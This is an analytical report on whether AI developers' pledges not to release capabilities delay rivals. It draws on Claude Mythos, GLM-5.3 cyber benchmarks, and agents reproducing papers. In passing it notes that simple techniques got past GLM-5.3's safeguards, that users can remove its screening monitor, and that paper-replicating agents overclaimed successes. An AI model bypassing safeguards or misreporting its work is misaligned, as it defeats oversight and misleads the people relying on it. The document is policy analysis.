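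Rates can also rise once people know that a capability is possible. Suppose the service's rate with nothing public is 0.6 a year, but doubles after six months because its government has noticed and pays for a larger programme. The expected wait drops from 20 months to under 13. 360 described Mythos as a capability that China could not do without, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Quartz (2026) quoted Zhou as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". Some of 360's work must have been under way before the Mythos preview in April, though it looks like a response to Mythos. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported that same month that 360 was already calling AI the core of its search for vulnerabilities. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, reviewed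 the company's announcements and took them as a sign that the underlying capabilities were maturing, even if 360 had overstated some of its claims.

Selling the model would have revealed its abilities just as clearly as the pledge did, so this effect counts against a pledge only when compared with saying nothing. A developer that wants the longest possible delay would keep the capability secret, but then nobody outside could check whether it was keeping its promise.

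Finally, rivals may react to the pledge itself by supplying what the developer withholds. In June 2026, a US export ban led to the suspension of Mythos and Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported that 360 and the Tokyo company Sakana AI both launched alternatives that week. Sakana's product coordinates several existing models to match Fable 5 on benchmarks, so the company did not have to train a frontier model. Customers who can't buy a product will look elsewhere, whether the cause is a government ban or a developer's pledge. In Commey's equations, too, a group puts more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to it.

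A pledge may also slow rivals down. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that a firm that falls behind may invest more to catch up, or less because there is less left to win. In its data on 30 frontier releases, the leading developer's typical release came one week after a rival's. A week is too short to train a model, so the leader may have held finished models and released them in response to competitors, although releases this frequent will sometimes fall close together by chance. If developers do hold finished models until a competitor moves, one developer's pledge could also delay the others' releases, and the added delay would be longer than the sum of the routes suggests.

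## When nothing is published: Claude Mythos Preview and the lag of open-weight models

A pledge has the best chance of adding delay when the developer keeps both the weights and the training method private, because nobody can then download the model or rebuild it from a paper. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-documented case. Less than five months later, a Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of a model with some of the same capabilities. Knowing how quickly open-weight developers generally catch up with closed models helps in judging whether the restriction delayed anyone.

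### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure this lag by matching an open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI collects its results in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies have also published results: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

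| Who measured it, and when | Ability tested | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

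Epoch AI's general index combines a model's benchmark results into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in October 2025 was around 7 points. The increase in the lag from three months to four is small given how uncertain the scores are. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 152 with a range from 148 to 159, and gives GPT-5.5 Pro a central estimate of 159. An average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison, but probably not reliable enough to distinguish a three-month lag from a four-month one.

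AISI tested separately whether a model can do one step of an attack and whether it can carry out a whole attack. For single steps, it used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and allowed five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

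AISI tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. The one it describes in detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, before stalling. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model tested, did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

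AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The scores also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. If the difference between the two kinds of test is real, a criminal who wants help with single steps will get an open-weight substitute sooner than one who wants a model to carry out the whole attack.

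It is unclear whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July figure looks clearly shorter. But Epoch later estimated that GLM-5.3, a newer and better model, was 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw to take control of a machine. Open models may have fallen further behind as closed ones improved at exploits, or the two sets of tests may weigh skills differently.

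The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks of various abilities, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months when the questions were public and by 8 to 10 months when they were private. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, and smaller developers have more reason to because they rely mainly on good scores to advertise their models. The private figure is probably the better guide to the lag on tasks that have no benchmark. Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, which few developers can have tuned their models for.

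### Why a lag is different from a pledge's effect

The four-month lag doesn't measure the delay a pledge adds, because most of the closed models in these comparisons were on sale the whole time. Anyone with an account could use Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched its cyber skills in June. People who wanted a private copy waited those four months even though no pledge was in force. Measuring a pledge's effect would require knowing whether a withheld model takes longer to match than one on sale, and what people would have done with the withheld model in the meantime.

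These measurements can also understate the lag because they count from a model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months. A model that never goes on sale, like the internal "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August, has no release date at all. Rivals who are four months behind the best product could therefore be much further behind the best model.

The comparison is also biased towards capabilities that were easy to match. It starts with an open model and finds the earlier closed model it equals, so the average leaves out any capability that no open model has yet reached. (Averaging only the teams that succeeded in rebuilding a model causes the same error.) AISI warns that its result reflects progress up to February 2026 and "is not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the jumps that came in April.

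These lags apply to groups that can run the largest open models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A person with one such card could wait several months longer than a company with a rack of specialised chips, unless somebody hosts the larger model with little vetting of users.

The lags provide a baseline. If keeping a model off the market slows competitors down, they should take longer than usual to match it.

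### From the Mythos announcement to downloadable weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the model from commercial release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

The main worry was the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely turn them into attacks. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview was much better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark from flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scored models on how close they got to full control. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview, sometimes with human hints,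 reached the top level on 21 of 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that level, on 2 flaws and with the help of custom tools.

On 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying developers. AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. People who wanted a generally strong hacking assistant could therefore try another company's model, though only on servers where OpenAI could monitor them. GPT-5.5 was a poorer substitute for writing browser exploits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos led by a wide margin on the Carnegie Mellon test, but at a very high price.

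The restricted model also kept improving. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed AISI's 32-step network in six of ten attempts and had beaten GPT-5.5. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before. A competitor matching the April version would still have been behind Anthropic's partners.

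On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released two models. Mythos 5, modestly better than Mythos Preview, stayed restricted. Anyone could buy the other, Fable 5, which hands cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Anthropic explains. The public could now use most of what the company had withheld, apart from the hacking skill that had caused the concern. Keeping the restriction now cost Anthropic much less, since it no longer had to give up ordinary customers.

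Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to limit both models to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Both returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction, although CAISI (2026) dates the open-weight release to 16 June. The restriction can't have caused GLM-5.2, because nobody trains a large model in a few days. It did remove a competitor just as the new model arrived, but only for 19 days, which is too short to learn anything about how fast rivals catch up.

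A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), security researchers worried that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking far more accessible. But it did not match Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had failed at almost every Firefox exploit.

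That may have been enough for many criminals. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single hard task, and that gangs gain most from a reasonably capable assistant they can run privately and use for everything from breaking into a victim's network to spreading across it. They had one from June, regardless of what Anthropic did with Mythos. The argument seems right for routine crime, but it applies less to a spy agency that needs a reliable way into an up-to-date browser.

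On 14 August, 129 days after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 and pledged to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company said it was doing this because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

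A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release of weights on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It may matter as a precedent, but the delay lasted only two weeks. No other open-weight model was as good, so people who needed their own copy probably had to wait the full two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released. Whoever runs the model can remove two of the protections Z.ai had added, a screen for risky requests and a monitor on the model's work.

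### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai's own results are mixed on whether GLM-5.3 is a substitute for Mythos. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. On ExploitBench, which appears to be the Carnegie Mellon browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. By these figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, which was the skill Anthropic had been worried about.

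Z.ai stood to gain from a comparison with Mythos. Its shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, although KrASIA notes that they fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3. The weaker exploit score is therefore more believable than the CyberGym score, since the company had little reason to publish a number that understated its model.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it does not show how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos.

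Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, went further in their own analysis on 29 September. They wrote that Anthropic had expected models like Mythos Preview to spread, and that "those models have now arrived". According to figures repeated in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Two equally good models would differ by at least this amount more than half the time, so this test provides no real evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

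Z.ai's comparison shows a wider gap, 54.4% against 78.0%, but it used a different Mythos model and a different scoring method. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the April model, while Z.ai compared it with the stronger Mythos 5. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card describes an average over 41 tasks that gives credit for partial progress, whereas the counts of 50 and 56 include only finished exploits. A model could finish about as many exploits as another and still have a lower average because it made less progress on the ones it failed.

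Anthropic has mixed interests here. It sells a competing product, so it gains little from telling customers that a cheaper model is nearly as good. But it wants governments to worry about open-weight models with few safeguards, and a close match makes its April restriction look far-sighted. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement.

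GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. On Epoch's cyber index, it matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of them at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but short of the leading models.

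These results suggest that whether GLM-5.3 could substitute for Mythos depends on the task. By August, GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for finding flaws, and it was probably close to the April version of Mythos at writing a single browser exploit. It probably wasn't an adequate substitute for carrying out a long attack without human help, so the wait for that use was probably longer than 143 days.

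Some damaging uses require less capability than Mythos had. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build one-click exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than starting from nothing, because a published fix shows where the flaw is, but even the best closed models were poor at it at the beginning of the year.

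### What would have happened without the restriction

If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the effect on attackers would have depended mostly on how well the company could block their requests.

The restriction achieved the most if the alternative was a release without effective safeguards, because anyone with a credit card could then have asked for exploits that day. A gang that later used GLM-5.3 to get exploits would have had the ability 143 days earlier, and people who can't run a model that size might have gained even more time. Attackers who were satisfied with GPT-5.5 and could get past OpenAI's controls would have gained 16 days.

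A general release with good safeguards would have helped attackers much less. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against those on Claude models. If Anthropic could have had equally good safeguards ready in April, it could have sold Mythos Preview then, as it later sold Fable 5, while withholding its dangerous capabilities. In that case, the restriction would have delayed ordinary customers by 63 days and attackers hardly at all. But the safeguards presumably weren't ready until June, so selling the model in April would probably have been much riskier than selling Fable 5 was.

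A general release might also have helped competitors catch up by giving them more outputs to collect and train on. Chinese models are often suspected of being built with this kind of distillation. GLM-5.3 arrived a little under five months after Mythos Preview, and AISI had found lags of 4 to 7 months behind generally available models. If withholding Mythos slowed Z.ai down, the lag still stayed within the usual range.

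That comparison rests on one case and could mislead in either direction. GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. If the index is right, the lag is longer than usual, and the restriction may have contributed to it. But Z.ai says it trained the model through practice on cyber tasks, which doesn't require outputs from Mythos. Anthropic's announcement may also have encouraged rivals, as publicity about GPT-3 did, though a general release would have done the same.

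Several commentators think the restriction made little difference. A column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and predicts that everyone will eventually run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may well be true, but the restriction could still delay the spread of these capabilities by some months, which is the most a pledge of this kind can do.

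A more specific objection is that the skill was never scarce. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Aisle, a security firm, claimed that its own AI agents were beating Mythos in several tests, but it sells those agents and has a commercial interest in the claim. The objection is also weaker for exploits than for finding flaws, where the gap was always narrower. The same article notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June. OpenAI makes organisations register to use its most capable hacking models, so this gave defenders a second supplier without helping criminals much.

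The record since August gives the sceptics some support. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI at Interconnects, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October. But attackers rarely say which model they used, and people disagree about some later incidents.

The restriction probably did nothing to slow rival laboratories. Criminals who would have bought exploit-writing from Anthropic may have waited up to about five months longer for it, or less if safeguards would have stopped some of them or GPT-5.5 met their needs. Intelligence services are the hardest group to assess, because a service with a comparable system of its own has no reason to reveal it. Anthropic's partners had the model throughout, and the company says they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Software maintainers outside the programme also had to wait, and the first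 such system that many of them could use without anyone's permission was also GLM-5.3.

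## When the paper is published: how often and how fast others rebuild the method

When a developer publishes its method but declines to sell the product, rivals still have to turn the description into a working system. In the hypothetical example of the intelligence service, a published paper added 1.4 to the yearly rate of success. A few studies provide data for estimating the real number, although none of them selected papers because they were dangerous.

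### One researcher and 255 papers

Much of the evidence on rebuilding methods from published papers comes from Edward Raff, a researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, who spent years implementing machine-learning papers out of interest. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers 255 papers that Raff first tried to implement between 2012 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162, or 64%.

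Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster and Raff measured 300 times, he counted the claim as confirmed because the two figures have the same order of magnitude. This standard is also sensible for judging a pledge, since a substitute can be adequate without matching the original exactly.

The 93 failures are harder to interpret. Raff may have given up too early, or the paper may have left out something essential. Some of the methods may also never have worked as claimed, in which case there was no capability to spread.

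In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) then calculated how long the successful reproductions had taken. Raff took start dates from the software he used to organise papers and end dates from the code's public history. Both dates were available for 90 of the 162 papers. The median time was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days.

The mean is much larger than the median because a few papers took years. If nine papers take 50 days each and a tenth takes 1,700, the median is 50 days and the mean is 215. Raff's sample probably mixed easy papers with very hard ones. If every paper had had the same chance of being finished each day, a mean of 218.8 days would imply that only about 22% were finished by day 54, but half were. A pledge made after publication may therefore add a few weeks if the method is easy to rebuild and years if it is hard, so the average is a poor guide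 to either case.

### Counting the papers that nobody has rebuilt yet

Both averages cover only successes, so they are too low. Survival analysis, a method from medicine, corrects for this. When a trial ends, researchers don't know how long the surviving patients will live, only that it is longer than the trial lasted. Raff treated a paper still not reproduced after 200 days of effort the same way, as one that takes more than 200 days. Statisticians call such a case "right-censored".

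Raff kept no record of the time spent on failures and so assigned each one 218.8 days, assuming that failures took at least as long as the average success. Using 53.5 days instead changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

The arithmetic from the earlier example of five teams also gives a rough rate for Raff. If the 72 successes without dates took as long on average as the other 90, and every failure took 218.8 days, Raff achieved one success per 344 days, or about 1.1 a year. That is a little lower than the 1.4 in the invented example.

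This rate is for one person working on and off. Raff warns that jobs, life events and work on several papers at once could have lengthened the times, and that the results are only initial evidence. A funded team working full time would probably have been quicker, while a less experienced person might never have managed to reproduce many of the papers.

### What made a paper quick to rebuild

Raff used a Cox model, which assumes that each feature of a paper multiplies the chance of success at every moment by a fixed factor:

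λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(x · β)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline chance of success at time t, x lists the paper's features, and β contains their estimated effects. If exp(β) is 2 for a feature, a method not yet rebuilt is twice as likely to be rebuilt on any given day when its paper has that feature.

Readability had by far the clearest effect. Raff called a paper "excellent" if one reading was enough to implement it, and "low" if it took six or more. The factors were 4.46 for excellent papers, 2.70 for good ones, 0.85 for "ok" and 0.27 for low, so an excellent paper had about 16 times the daily chance of being implemented that a low one had. Some of this is probably circular, because a paper that is hard to implement gets reread, and each extra reading lowers its score. Still, Raff's result suggests that a developer who wants to share a finding but not the method could slow others down by writing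 less about how to carry it out.

Papers whose authors had released code had a factor of 1.52, which was not statistically significant. The standard error is consistent with values from roughly 0.8 to 2.8. Raff never looked at the code, so the comparison can't show how much it would have helped, though it can show whether authors who share code also write papers that are easier to follow. The result is therefore no evidence that a developer gains nothing by keeping its code private.

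In the 2019 analysis, success was also strongly related to whether the authors answered questions by email, which suggests that some of the papers relied on tacit knowledge. A developer that has made a non-deployment pledge could decline to answer such questions and lose little by doing so.

Even open code and data don't guarantee that others can reproduce a paper's results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an earlier attempt to do this for eight language-processing papers, which succeeded for only 25% of them.

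### AI agents working from the paper

Raff's work took eight years, but AI agents can now attempt the same kind of task for a few dollars. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, along with any materials the authors had released. They sorted the papers into three tiers based on what had been released.

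| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the authors' model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model first | 33 | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 33 | 15% |

For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, from the least resource-intensive experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images. The agent had to reach the target, within a set tolerance, in an experiment it had run itself. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then scored each attempt from 0 to 10 based on its logs and outputs, and a score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. It ignored the agents' own reports, which claimed 128 reproductions, and confirmed only 73. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with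 those of three human graders.

No experiment needed more than an estimated 96 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip. Most agents stopped long before using up their allowance. Failed attempts used 29% of it on average, and a common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Runs cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Only 13 of 132 attempts without code worked, which comes to about $124 per success if those runs cost the same as the others.

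The fall from 41% to 15% may not be due to withheld code alone, because the tiers contain different papers and those without code may have been harder for other reasons. The gap between the first two tiers is small enough to be chance, especially as each agent tried each paper only once. The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, because testing Claude, GPT or Gemini would have cost too much. The percentages are therefore likely to be well below what the best agents could do in late 2026. They are more useful as a guide to what a group with a modest budget could do with mostly self-hosted models.

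### Stronger agents

*PaperBench* (2025), an earlier and better-known test, requires agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch, without the authors' code. Its creators worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small tasks that are graded separately. A score of 50% means that an agent earned half of the available credit, not that it replicated half of the papers.

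*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent in early 2025 scored 21%. On a subset of papers that people also attempted, the agent scored 27% and the people scored 41%.

Much higher scores have appeared since, but mostly on a cheaper version of the test called Code-Dev, which grades only how well the submitted code is written and doesn't run it (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Code-Dev score of 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. A similar system, DeepCode, scored 73.5, and an earlier one, PaperCoder, scored 45.1. These scores can't be compared with the 21% because code can look right and still fail to produce the result. Hu and colleagues describe programs that run without errors but use a generic algorithm instead of the paper's.

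Leading developers no longer seem to rely on PaperBench. OpenAI still used a ten-paper subset for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and that model came within one percentage point of the company's best score. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI had moved to other tests of AI research. Astra scored 78% on one of them, a set of 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Such debugging is a large part of the tacit knowledge that used to make published methods hard to rebuild, so this result may matter more for pledges than a further gain on PaperBench would.

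The newest agents can also match experts at some of the work of building a language model. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), at least one agent beat the human baseline on five of six tasks. The score for pre-training, the first and longest stage, was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77 and the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 13.60, against 14.17 for the human-designed baseline. On post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, the best agents roughly equalled but did not beat the baseline.

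People can also train agents specifically to replicate papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers. For each task, they blacked out a results figure and gave the agent one hour on a seventh of an H200 chip to reproduce it, scaling the experiment down where necessary. They trained a small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its programmer. They tested Faraday on tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on, and 60% of the time it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. The average gain across the test tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. But Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, so groups that could never train a frontier model could achieve this kind of improvement. They would still need an OpenAI account, or an open-weight model good enough to replace GPT-5.5.

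The most impressive result also has the narrowest scope. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each of a paper's claims into a target and collect evidence that it had met it. A summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs over four papers. However, different runs split the same paper into different targets, so the agent had some influence over what it was graded on.

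### What agents do without a paper

Testing agents without access to a paper helps show how much the paper contributes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two conference submissions that were not yet public and gave an agent only the research question. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Claude Opus 4.8 and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work.

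The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of its papers. It tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, answered criticism by adding caveats, and gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It left more than half of the model credit unused. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since July. But if the pattern holds, agents are good at implementing a published method and much worse at devising one themselves. A developer that keeps its method secret would then be withholding something agents can't yet easily replace, while one that publishes the method but withholds the code or the product would be relying on obstacles that get easier to overcome every few months.

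### Many attempts and rough copies

A 15% success rate is less reassuring if many people try. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have an 80% chance of producing at least one success. At RECLAIM's average price, ten attempts cost about $122.

That calculation probably overstates the danger, because the 15% is a share of papers and each agent tried each paper only once. An agent might succeed with the same five papers every time and never with the other 28, for instance because those 28 leave out a crucial setting. Ten attempts at a paper would then be no more likely to succeed than one. The chance of success within ten attempts is presumably between 15% and 80%.

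Hugging Face's public challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked volunteers with coding agents to test the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. One team's failure therefore often doesn't show that a paper's method can't be rebuilt, although some of the conflicts may be the judge's mistakes.

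The published tests may also set a higher standard than misuse requires. In RECLAIM, 76 of the 400 attempts carried out the method faithfully but did not match the paper's reported result. Counting them as successes would raise the overall success rate from 18% to 37%. A fraudster who wants to imitate voices can fool someone on the telephone without matching the paper's accuracy. For other uses, a near miss can be useless. An agent that is slightly worse at each step of a 32-step break-in, for example, may never complete it.

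Whoever rebuilds a method also has to test whether the copy works. This is easy for a tool that finds software flaws, which can be tried on programs with known flaws, but much harder for a model that designs proteins, which requires a laboratory experiment. Agents' tendency to report success too readily would therefore delay misuse of protein-design models more than misuse of flaw-finding tools.

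### Larger models and missing data

Most of the papers in these studies need far less computing than a frontier model. RECLAIM's limit of 96 chip-hours is enough to use the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends just for running Kimi K3 for an hour and a half. Agents also did worst on the papers that needed the most computing, succeeding in only one of 48 attempts. They used only 6% of their computing allowance on those papers, so a shortage of chips didn't stop them. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers that need more computing are also more complicated. OpenAI similarly says that Astra's good results on a small training exercise do not demonstrate that it could design and operate a frontier-scale run.

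A cheaper and more skilled agent removes one of the few remaining difficulties for a company or state that can pay for the computing.

RECLAIM provides little evidence about the effect of withholding data, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out papers whose datasets were unavailable. If the data are private and hard to replace, even an agent that writes perfect code would have nothing to train the model on.

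Researchers who publish conference papers also generally want others to be able to repeat their work. A developer that has promised not to sell a capability can publish its results but leave out the settings, data sources and failed experiments. Rebuilding the method from such a report should take longer than Raff's 54 days, but how much longer depends on who tries and what they already have, as the histories of withheld language, speech and protein models show.

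## Language, speech and protein models that were withheld and then rebuilt

Between 2019 and 2024, several developers announced an AI system but withheld the model, code or training method. The table compares five cases, with speech cloning on two rows because two companies withheld similar systems. The lag is the time from the announcement until people could download or buy something comparable from someone else.

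| System and date | What the developer made available | What it withheld, and why | First public equivalent | Lag | Who built it, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and a small version | Full model, training code and data, over misuse | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Two master's students, about $50,000 of computing per run |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper, then paid hosted access | Weights, over misuse and for revenue | OPT-175B, May 2022, for researchers on request | 23 months | Meta, about $6 million of computing |
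| VALL-E, January 2023 | Paper | Code and weights; the paper warned of impersonation | ElevenLabs' service, January 2023; downloadable VALL-E X, August 2023 | Weeks; 7 months | A start-up; an independent programmer; costs unknown |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Samples, and access for a few partners | Custom voices for the public, over impersonation | ElevenLabs' service, January 2023 | None | A start-up, cost unknown |
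| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper and a limited free website | Code and weights, mainly for commercial reasons | HelixFold3 and Chai-1, August and September 2024 | 4 months | Baidu and a start-up, costs unknown |
| o1, September 2024 | Paid hosted access | Training method and full reasoning, partly to keep a lead | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | DeepSeek, about $0.3 million on top of a $5.6 million base model |

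Only the GPT-2 and speech-system cases come close to a non-deployment pledge. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and o1 from the start or soon after, but these two cases still help estimate how long rivals need to work out details the developer withheld.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced on 14 February that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

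In May OpenAI turned this into a "staged release" of steadily larger versions. The first version, already out by then, was only 8% the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Selected research partners had the full model months earlier.

By August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none of them had published a full-sized copy. Two master's students at Brown University published one on 22 August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.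 Their copy predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the largest version OpenAI had released.

One training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Shevlane reports that the students used about $500,000 worth of computing in all, most of it wasted, since the first of their ten models was the best. One of the students thought a patient person could rebuild the model for under $10,000.

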